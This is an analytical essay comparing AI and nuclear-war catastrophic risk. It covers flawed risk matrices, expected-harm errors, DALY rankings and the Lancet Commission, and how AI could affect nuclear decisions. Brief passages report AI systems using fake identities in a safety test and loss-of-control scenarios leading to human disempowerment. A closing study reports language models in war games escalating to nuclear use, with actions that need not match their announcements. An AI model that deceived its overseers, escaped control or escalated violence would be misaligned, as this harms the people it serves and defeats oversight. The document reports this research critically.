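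These conditions leave very little choice in how to color a matrix. Suppose a 3×3 matrix has boundaries at one third and two thirds on each scale, and the cell for high likelihood and medium severity is red while the cell for medium likelihood and medium severity is green. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.65 is green and has a size (likelihood times severity) of 0.42, but a risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.35 is red and has a size of only 0.25. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. It also can't be in the lowest row or column, because those cells include risks close to zero.

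Only one way of colouring a 3×3 matrix in three colours meets all the conditions. The lowest row and column are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A 4×4 matrix also has only one valid colouring. Few designers seem to know this. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells represented less risk than yellow ones.

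Even the permitted colouring underrates rare catastrophes, because every hazard in the lowest likelihood band is green, however severe. On the 3×3 matrix, a 30 per cent chance of the worst possible harm would be green.

### Range compression and a wrong order

Risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

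The next table scores three invented threats using the British register's bands for likelihood and deaths.

| Threat | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 6% | 250 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Engineered epidemic | 4% | 1 million | 3 | 5 | 15 | 40,000 |
| Dam failure | 4% | 900 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |

The chemical leak gets the highest score although it has the lowest expected toll. The epidemic's expected toll is more than 2,600 times the leak's, but the epidemic scores one point lower.

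Part of the error arises because the top impact band has no upper limit. If the impact scale continued upwards in fivefold steps, the epidemic would score 9 for impact and 27 overall, and rank first.

Multiplying the scores causes a separate error. The Cabinet Office describes both scales as logarithmic, with each likelihood band about five times as likely as the one below. Moving up one band on either scale therefore multiplies the expected harm by about five, so the scores should be added. A risk that scores 3 and 3 has roughly the same expected harm as one that scores 1 and 5, since both pairs add to 6, but their products are 9 and 5. Multiplying logarithmic scores favours middling risks over rare catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an AI disaster. Krisper notes that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, adds its logarithmic scores instead.

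Adding the scores still leaves the chemical leak (8) ahead of the dam failure (7), because the leak is just above the boundary between two likelihood bands and the dam failure is just below it. Any system of bands will produce some errors of this kind. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, according to Krisper, and this would lower the scores of the most extreme hazards.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

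Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank two hazards less accurately than a coin toss if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning the most severe hazards tend to be the least likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a 2×2 matrix on which every hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity. The matrix rates hazards low if they are low on both scales and medium if they are high on only one.

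Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and the boundary on each scale is 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a frequency of 0.40 is rated low, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Whenever two hazards get different ratings, the one rated higher is the smaller risk, so choosing at random would identify the larger risk more often than the ratings do.

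Real hazards often follow this pattern to some extent, because people work hard to keep severe harms rare. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more serious infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Even so, every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low. The researchers found misordered pairs only after adding four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

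A negative correlation between likelihood and severity doesn't guarantee a bad ranking. Range compression was easier to find, since risks with the same low rating differed in size by a factor of 1,000, even though both scales were logarithmic.

### A product of averages

Using actual probabilities and death tolls avoids the problems with bands, but multiplying them can still give the wrong expected harm. An analyst who is unsure of both likelihood and severity may multiply the average of one by the average of the other, which is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. The expected harm equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the analyst will underestimate it if likelihood and severity tend to rise together.

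A more capable AI model might make attacks both more likely and more deadly. Suppose an analyst thinks future models are equally likely to be weak or strong. If strong models do increase both likelihood and severity, multiplying the average likelihood of an attack by the average severity would underestimate the expected deaths.

| | Weak models | Strong models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05% |
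| Deaths in an attack | 1 million | 100 million | 50.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 2 million | About 1 million |

Multiplying the first two averages gives about 530,000 expected deaths a year from AI misuse, roughly half the true figure. If nuclear war has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing 80 million people, its expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. An analyst who multiplies the averages would therefore wrongly rank nuclear war above AI misuse.

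The error can also go the other way. If developers guarded strong models so well that the two yearly chances swapped places, the averages would stay the same, but the expected toll would be only 60,000.

An analyst can avoid the error by using the average severity of the attacks that actually happen. In the original example most of these would involve strong models, so the average would be about 95 million deaths, and 1.05 per cent of that is about 1 million. A survey that asks separately how likely an attack is and how many people it could kill may not produce this average, because respondents may be imagining weak models for one answer and strong models for the other.

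### Adversaries who respond to defences

Analysts of terrorism often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. The same formula works well for floods, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The threat is the flow of the river, which does not depend on the vulnerability, the chance that a levee fails. Terrorists can choose targets because they are weak, so the chance of an attack can depend on vulnerability.

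Terrorists can choose a target after seeing how well each one is defended, so the three factors depend on one another. The review committee concluded that multiplying them does not adequately calculate terrorism risk. Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study, had warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The committee also advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single risk measure.

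Officials who can't estimate the factors may end up ranking by something simpler. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributes American security grants, set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess each one. It gave threat a weight of only 20 per cent, or 10 per cent in some programmes. The National Research Council found that the formula came close to ranking places by population.

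Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula also can't show how best to divide a defence budget. Brown and Cox (2011) describe in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* how a ranking can make itself wrong. Suppose a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and terrorists learn the order. They avoid the top two because the government will be ready for them, and the bottom two because those will probably fail, so the middle attack becomes the most likely. Terrorists who trusted the government's judgement might instead choose whichever attack it thought most likely to succeed, and any ranking would then appear correct.

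Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare fully for one plan, reducing its toll to 100,000, or partly for both, reducing each toll to 200,000. The defender's best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if plan B will work.

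| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't test plan B | Expected deaths if the attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| Everything against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Suppose an attacker prefers plan B to plan A, but there is a 40 per cent chance that B won't work. The probability of A is zero if the attacker can't test B, and 40 per cent if the attacker can test it and switch to A when it won't work. The probability therefore changes even though the defender knows the same things about the two plans in both cases. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can test B can limit the worst expected toll by splitting the budget between defences against A and B.

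Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or an earthquake. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can give a probability for an attack. A defender can average over what an attacker might discover, as Brown and Cox accept. But the result describes the risk under one set of defences, and the defender has to recalculate it when those defences change.

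This affects comparisons of AI with nuclear war because the formula fits some routes to catastrophe better than others. Fixed probabilities are a reasonable way to model a false alarm caused by a faulty chip, since no one chooses when the chip fails. They fit AI-assisted terrorism less well because terrorists adapt to obstacles. The same may be true of loss of control, since the fake identities in AISI's July 2026 test suggest that AI systems may also adapt.

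Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses one. These models require assumptions about the attacker's goals, which may be even harder to judge for an AI system than for a terrorist group.

### Heavy-tailed harms

A harm has a heavy tail if its probability falls slowly as its size increases. In the invented example below, each outcome kills 100 times as many people as the one before but is still a tenth as likely.

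| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | 90% |

The rarest outcome accounts for 90 per cent of expected deaths. If each outcome were instead 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the mildest would account for 90 per cent.

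When a risk has a heavy tail, expected harm depends mostly on the probability of the worst events, which is the hardest to estimate. If the annual chance of a billion deaths were 0.03 per cent instead of 0.01, the total would rise from about 111,000 expected deaths a year to 311,000. The historical record is little help, because a typical century would include about ten of the mildest events, one that killed 100,000 people and none of the larger ones. Its average toll would be 1,100 deaths a year, about a hundredth of the true expected toll.

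The superforecasters' 2022 estimates show how much a small chance of extinction can matter when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, their median probabilities by 2100 were 4 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.074 per cent for extinction. For AI, they were 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of a population of 8 billion, expected deaths would be about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons. Extinction accounts for more than two thirds of the AI total but less than a sixth of the nuclear one.

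If these lesser catastrophes kill a fifth of humanity instead, nuclear weapons rank first, with 69 million expected deaths against 58 million for AI. Nuclear weapons overtake AI once the share killed passes about 14 per cent. The tournament's headline medians don't include how deadly forecasters expected the lesser catastrophes to be, so they aren't enough to determine which hazard has the higher expected toll.

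### What matrices do well and how to repair them

Matrices are easy to make and read. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says they help keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, provided managers use the results to inform decisions rather than make them. A matrix that meets Cox's condition of weak consistency reliably separates the largest risks from the smallest, which may be all a hospital manager needs to sort dozens of hazards. It is much less useful for comparing AI risk with nuclear war, because both are rare and extreme and could easily fall in the same cell.

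Each of the usual repairs fixes only some of the faults. Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical ranges, computer simulation and exceedance curves.

| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic bands, with scores added | The penalty that multiplication puts on rare catastrophes | Differences within a band and errors at its edges |
| Exceedance curve | Reliance on a single scenario, and the open top band | Uncertainty about the rarest outcomes |
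| Stated ranges | False precision | Correlation, unless analysts estimate likelihood and severity together |

An exceedance curve shows how much of the risk lies in a heavy tail, although the tail is still hard to estimate. None of these fixes accounts for an adversary, since even a carefully drawn curve can change once an attacker sees the defences and responds to them.

Giving a range for each score can show that the scores are too close to rank reliably. In a demonstration for the National Research Council, Department of Homeland Security officials scored the security of a district of Chicago at 52.48 before a set of hypothetical improvements and 68.78 after them, and called this a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. If each score was accurate only to within 20 per cent, the first could have been 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the order. One of the department's terrorism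 models could display its uncertainty, but analysts usually left it out because they thought decision-makers did not want it.

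## Rankings in a common unit or on several scales

Measuring harm in a common unit avoids two faults of the risk matrix, because such a unit has no top band and can meaningfully be multiplied by a probability. Health researchers have such a unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). In October 2026 an international commission used it to compare malicious AI and nuclear war with 15 other dangers, including obesity and climate change.

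One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. Global health studies, such as *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), calculate DALYs by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by the disability's severity. They measure the years lost to early death against a lifespan of nearly 90 years, so a death at 30 counts as about 60 DALYs. Ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two.

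### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The medical journal *The Lancet* announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME (2022) introduced the project with a list of threats that included pandemics, climate change and conflict, but not AI or nuclear weapons. In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray says that the commissioners had AI on their own list from their first discussions, and that there was "a lot of giggling" about it.

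For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one up to 2100. Its main figure is the difference between the two in DALYs, which it calls the "amenable" burden, meaning the health loss that policy could still prevent. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C. Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the results for six of the threats:

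| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

For comparison, Covid-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs, and the Commission expects all disease and injury to cause 246 billion by 2100. Dockrill (2026) warns in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* against adding up the totals for different threats, because they overlap. Someone with little education and a low income may also be obese, and the same early death would then count three times.

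A measure of avoidable harm is useful to a government that wants to know where it could do the most good, but it does not measure risk. A disease that will kill millions whatever anyone does would score low, because little of that harm is avoidable. The score also depends on which futures the modellers consider plausible. If they had taken 3°C of warming as the worst case instead of 4.4°C, climate change would have scored lower, even though the actual risk would be the same.

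Dockrill and Kanem even describe the test for getting onto the list differently. According to Dockrill, each of the 15 threats other than AI and nuclear conflict has an avoidable burden of more than a billion DALYs. At the launch, Kanem described the test as a billion DALYs in the reference scenario, the Commission's central forecast, which would include harm that nobody can prevent. Either way, a billion DALYs is a low threshold for a catastrophe on the scale of a century. Murray told Stanford Medicine in June that climate change was a serious but not catastrophic risk this century, yet four months later the report counted it among its catastrophic threats.

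### A separate class for extinction

The Commission ranked threats in two ways, by avoidable health loss in DALYs and by the worst that could happen. The second ranking is a pyramid, with the only two threats classed as having "extinction potential" at the top: malicious AI, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. On the DALY scale, obesity ranks far above both.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also kill everyone, but the Commission left them out because it considered them too unlikely before 2100. If it used figures like those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, its probability cut-off lies between their estimates of 0.004 per cent for extinction from natural causes and 0.074 per cent for extinction from nuclear weapons.

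By contrast, the Commission excluded "mirror life" because it thought it too early to quantify the danger. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all known life, and the immune system might have no defence against them, but nobody has made one. A threat can therefore be missing from the ranking either because it is small or because nobody can measure it. The Commission might also have excluded malicious AI, since no AI catastrophe has happened either. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with Murray, calls malicious AI a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account.

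### Where the AI and nuclear totals come from

The obesity figures are based on decades of health records. Extinction has no such record to model, so the Commission turned to expert opinion and superforecasters. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the Commission's odds of extinction to the 2022 tournament. The Commission also uses the tournament's definition of extinction. Its odds therefore repeat the tournament's forecasts and do not independently confirm them.

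Infosalus reports that the totals for AI and nuclear conflict reflect both impact and probability. This explains why measures to prevent nuclear conflict would save only about 133 million lives, when Xia and colleagues estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. The 133 million is an average over many futures, most of them without a nuclear war. A 2.7 per cent chance of a war that kills 5 billion people would give the same average, as would a 13 per cent chance of one that kills a billion.

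According to *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), the Commission considered nuclear outcomes ranging from no deaths to extinction. It described both risks as having an immense consequence and a probability much less than one, and acknowledged that its conclusion was tenuous.

The nuclear total is about 70 DALYs per death, although a person of roughly average age who dies now loses about 60. The other 10 or so may come from hunger and illness among survivors, or from an assumption that famine kills many children.

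The same rate gives a rough check on how much the totals depend on the choice of forecasters. The table converts the tournament's medians into expected DALYs, assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of 8 billion people.

| Source of the odds | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Domain experts | 21.8 billion | 7.3 billion |
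| Lancet Commission's own totals | 10.4 billion | 9.35 billion |

The Commission's AI total lies between the other two. Its nuclear total is higher than both, but would match the nuclear specialists' if the lesser catastrophes killed about 15 per cent of humanity instead of 10. The important difference is between the first two rows, where replacing superforecasters with AI specialists multiplies the AI total by seven and moves AI from well below income inequality to almost level with obesity. The Commission's totals for AI and nuclear conflict differ by only 11 per cent, so their order could easily change with another group of forecasters or another guess about how deadly a nuclear war would be.

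Murray told Stanford Medicine that it probably doesn't matter whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1, 5 or 10 per cent, because any of these is a real catastrophic risk. That is reasonable for deciding whether AI belongs at the top of the pyramid, but on the DALY scale the choice affects AI's rank. At 70 DALYs a death, the extinction of 8 billion people would amount to 560 billion DALYs, more than twice the expected burden of all disease and injury to 2100. A 1 per cent chance of that counts as 5.6 billion DALYs, far less than obesity. A 5 per cent chance counts as 28 billion, which would put AI first on the list, and a 10 per cent chance counts as 56 billion. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

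### What "malicious AI" includes

The AI threat the Commission describes is mainly biological. Dockrill quotes the report's definition, "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons". Murray, speaking to Stanford Medicine, gave most attention to AI that helps design a lethal and highly transmissible pathogen. Natural diseases that kill their hosts too quickly tend to die out, but a terrorist would not care whether a pathogen lasted, so evolution offers less protection against a designed one.

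The report also discusses other routes. Cribb quotes a passage on loss of control, in which AI systems develop goals of their own that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination". Loss of control fits the label badly because it can happen without a malicious AI system or a malicious user.

The mixture makes the odds harder to interpret. The tournament asked about engineered diseases separately from AI, and some forecasters may have counted an AI-designed pathogen as a disease. If the AI forecasts mostly reflect fear of losing control of AI, the Commission has attached the odds of one event to the description of another. A government that used the AI total to set its budget for screening synthetic DNA orders could then spend far too much or far too little.

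### From avoidable harm to the headlines

*'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), from Common Dreams, quotes a *Lancet* editorial published with the report, which said that both dangers remained unlikely but would "inflict an apocalypse on humanity" if they came about. Some coverage named both dangers in the headline, including *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, which also gives the low likelihood in its first sentence. Euronews named both in its headline, "Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100, scientists warn", but left nuclear war out of the title it set for sharing on social media, *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026).

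A commentary on the Chinese portal Phoenix went further. Its title, *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), means "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". It concludes from the DALY totals that AI would do far more damage than nuclear conflict. The totals differ by only 11 per cent, and the hazard with the higher total can still be the less likely to kill everyone.

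The 2022 tournament better supports the headline, since superforecasters and specialists both judged AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. But the tournament's participants made that judgement four years earlier, and it is not a finding of the Commission.

### What a unit of health leaves out

If a government used AI to watch everyone, crush all opposition and stay in power for centuries, while its subjects lived long and healthy lives, the loss in DALYs would be zero. The Delphi panel of AI specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralisation of power within five years at 18 per cent under business as usual. Carlsmith's argument also ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which need not mean that anyone is ill or dead. Nuclear war could destroy free institutions too, but it would also kill enormous numbers of people, so DALYs would capture at least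 part of the disaster. Measuring both hazards in DALYs therefore probably leaves out more of the harm from AI than from nuclear war.

Money covers more kinds of damage than DALYs do, but an analyst who uses it has to put a price on life. Every scale with more than one kind of harm implies such a price, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The Delphi study treated a million deaths and $100 billion of damage as equally catastrophic, which implies $100,000 a life. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that price, a million deaths would equal $13 trillion of damage, and many of the financial disasters that reached the panel's top level would fall far below it.

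DALYs also leave out permanence, since they measure how many years of health people lose but not whether their society can recover. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as one from which there is "no way back". Two disasters that each killed 2 billion people could score the same even if survivors rebuilt within a century after one and never rebuilt after the other.

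DALYs leave out people who would have been born after a disaster, because a DALY is a loss to someone who exists. The Commission's result for education depends partly on this. Better schooling lowers the future burden of disease both because educated people are healthier and because they have fewer children, and a smaller population has less illness. That makes sense in health planning but is strange when applied to extinction. If humanity died out in 2050, this would count as preventing about 160 billion DALYs of ordinary disease and injury that the Commission expects over the following 50 years.

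### Counting future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people would say the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank first can depend on whether those descendants are counted. Nuclear weapons rank first by expected deaths if we use the superforecasters' 2022 medians and assume that each catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of 8 billion people. Extinction would also prevent future births, assumed here to be 100 million a year, somewhat fewer than today's roughly 130 million. If a catastrophe has a chance *c* of killing a fifth of humanity and a chance *e* of causing extinction,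 the expected loss is *c* × 1.6 billion + *e* × (8 billion + *F*), where *F* is the number of future people counted.

For AI, *c* is 1.75 per cent and *e* is 0.38 per cent, while for nuclear weapons they are 3.926 per cent and 0.074 per cent. Someone who discounts the future gives slightly less weight to a life the later it begins. At a yearly discount rate *r*, an endless series of 100 million births a year is worth 100 million / *r* people today.

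| Future people who count | *F* | Expected loss, AI | Expected loss, nuclear | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58 million | 69 million | Nuclear |
| All, discounted at 3% a year | 3.3 billion | 71 million | 71 million | Level |
| All, discounted at 1% a year | 10 billion | 96 million | 76 million | AI |
| The next 1,000 years of births, no discount | 100 billion | 438 million | 143 million | AI |

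AI moves to first place on these forecasts once *F* passes about 3.4 billion, which is 26 years of births at the present rate. Even a person who gives full weight to the next generation and none to any later one would therefore put AI first.

Every row uses the same forecasts, so the disagreement is entirely about values. Some philosophers hold that failing to bring a person into existence harms nobody. On that view, the first row is correct and nuclear weapons remain the greater danger. Economists routinely discount future money, partly because people will probably be richer later, but that reason does not apply to lives.

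The calculation also assumes that humanity recovers fully from any catastrophe short of extinction. If one in thirteen of the lesser nuclear catastrophes led to a collapse that prevented as many future lives as extinction would, and no lesser AI catastrophe did, nuclear weapons would again equal AI in the bottom row. The tournament's medians don't include the chance of such a collapse.

### Ranking by deliberation

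Analysts who use a common unit settle these questions before anyone sees the ranking, often without saying so. Another approach is to keep deaths, money, permanence and other concerns on separate scales and ask people to weigh them openly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, published one such method, the deliberative method for ranking risks, in 2001. They developed it using an imaginary middle school whose pupils faced 22 risks, including bus accidents and lightning.

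Analysts first define the hazards and choose the attributes by which people judge them. The attributes include deaths in an average year and in the worst event, how well scientists understand the hazard, and whether people can control their own exposure. The analysts then describe each hazard on a summary sheet in the same format, with ranges where the numbers are uncertain.

Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone. Participants also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the analyst calculates the ranking those weights imply. Someone who ranked a hazard near the top may find that the weights put it near the bottom, and has to decide which answer was mistaken. The participants then discuss their reasons in a group, agree on a joint ranking and rank the hazards once more in private. This final ranking shows whether the discussion changed people's minds or they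 only stopped voicing their disagreement.

Nobody seems to have put AI and nuclear war through the full procedure. A summary sheet for them might start like this:

| Attribute | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 4% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Avoidable DALYs to 2100 (Lancet Commission) | 10.4 billion, for malicious use | 9.35 billion |
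| Lasting loss of freedom | Possible without any deaths | Possible, mostly after mass deaths |
| Evidence about how likely it is | Laboratory tests, some records of misuse, forecasts | 81 years without use, false alarms, forecasts |

Neither hazard is worse in every row, so the ranking depends on how the rows are weighted. On the first two rows alone, AI ranks first for anyone who considers extinction more than about seven times as bad as a catastrophe that humanity survives. A panellist who counts only deaths, and expects the lesser catastrophe to kill a fifth of humanity, considers extinction five times as bad and ranks nuclear weapons first. Someone who shares Parfit's view would use a far higher ratio and rank AI first. Two panellists who disagree could at least find out whether they differ about this ratio or about the forecasts.

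The method doesn't improve the forecasts. A panel whose sheet gives the wrong probability of extinction will reach a poor ranking, however carefully it weighs that number. The analysts also influence the ranking a good deal by choosing the attributes. Leaving out a row for lost freedom would lower AI's rank, much as using DALYs does, while including three rows on different aspects of extinction might raise it.

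### Ten homeland security hazards

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis applied the deliberative method to national security in a 2015 study of ten hazards that concern the US Department of Homeland Security. The hazards included natural disasters such as hurricanes and pandemic influenza, industrial accidents, and terrorist attacks, including the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The method let them compare these hazards without a single measure of risk, which the National Research Council had advised the department not to use.

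Such different events were hard to describe on the same sheet. Hurricanes strike the United States often enough for analysts to average the damage, but no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. Such an attack looks enormous when measured by deaths in the worst event, but minor when measured by average yearly deaths if its probability is low. The sheets therefore give panellists both figures.

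Lundberg had also tested the approach with panels for a doctoral dissertation at RAND. He found enough consistency and agreement in the rankings, and enough satisfaction among the participants, to recommend it for homeland security. The agreement suggests that people understood the task and could apply their values consistently, but they all relied on the same sheets, so it isn't evidence that the ranking is correct. The study covered nuclear terrorism rather than nuclear war and did not include AI, so its results can't settle how AI compares with nuclear war.

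### RAND's assessment for the US government

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND. The assessment, led by Willis and published in 2024, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The Lancet Commission had dropped the last two because they were so unlikely, but RAND had to include them because the law named them.

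The law's threshold is harm serious enough to set back human civilisation on a global scale. That is much vaguer than a threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, but it can include disasters that DALYs don't measure, such as a lasting collapse of government. RAND considered damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths, and described the hazards side by side instead of combining the different kinds of harm into one score.

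This arrangement makes differences in the evidence easy to see. Geologists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and surveys of the sky, and the rate will hardly change in a human lifetime. An estimate of AI risk has no such record and could be out of date within months. A single list would put the two estimates side by side as if they were equally reliable.

RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the following decade. Showing that a risk is growing takes less evidence than estimating its size, because an analyst can know that a danger is increasing without knowing whether it began at 0.1 or 5 per cent. But knowing the direction isn't enough to rank risks. If AI risk is growing faster than nuclear risk, it may already be larger, or it may still be much smaller.

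## Threats that act through one another

AI could help cause a nuclear war or help prevent one, but ranking the two as separate threats assumes that each death belongs to only one of them. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, spent 18 months studying such connections, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI mainly changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". If so, many of the people AI kills will die in wars or epidemics, and analysts will have to decide which hazard to count them under.

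### How AI could change nuclear risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who identified eight ways to use AI in a nuclear force. These include weapons research, maintenance, early warning and advice to a president. Participants thought weapons research might be one of the less risky uses and advice on decisions could be extremely risky. Their example of research, simulating explosions and ageing warheads, matters mostly to states that already have nuclear weapons. AI help with weapon design could also speed up proliferation, but a new nuclear state would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

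Governments seem unlikely to let AI launch nuclear weapons by itself. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that none of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army concerned nuclear decisions, though an army might not publish such a request. The commentary argues that the greater danger is AI's effect on the people who make those decisions.

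AI could shorten the time leaders have to check a warning of nuclear attack and respond, which has traditionally been 15 to 30 minutes. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Missiles launched from submarines close to a coast could already arrive that quickly.

In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, if officers take two minutes on average to explain a false warning, the chance that it is still unexplained is 0.06 per cent after 15 minutes but 8 per cent after five. AI could reduce that chance by analysing sensor data faster. If the average fell to one minute, only 0.7 per cent of false warnings would remain unexplained after five minutes. In this model, AI makes false alarms more dangerous only if it shortens the time leaders have by a larger factor than the time officers need. But the model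 leaves out diplomacy. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis by giving governments time to talk.

Cyberattacks could also raise the risk of nuclear war. In 1979 a simulated attack got into NORAD's live display by mistake, and a hacker could try to produce the same effect on purpose. If an AI system combines data from many sensors, an attacker could also try to fool it with misleading inputs, a weakness that developers have found very hard to remove. An attack on communications could be dangerous even without a false alarm, because a leader who expects to lose contact with the missiles has a reason to launch them early. AI can help defenders find flaws in such systems, but as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Converging Risks* (2026), it can also help attackers exploit them faster.

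AI could raise the risk of war even if it worked perfectly. A system that could find hidden submarines or mobile missiles might tempt their owner to fire them before losing them. Fear of a rival's AI could have a similar effect. AI Frontiers observes that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, but that leaders seem to regard falling behind in AI as total defeat.

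Other uses of AI could lower the risk. The Federation of American Scientists recommends prioritizing maintenance, searching for cyber weaknesses, and verification (checking that states keep their arms agreements). It also warns against letting these systems drift into more sensitive roles.

### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known evidence about how AI might advise a leader comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Payne at King's College London. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear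 war.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic strikes, such as attacks on cities, in 76 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

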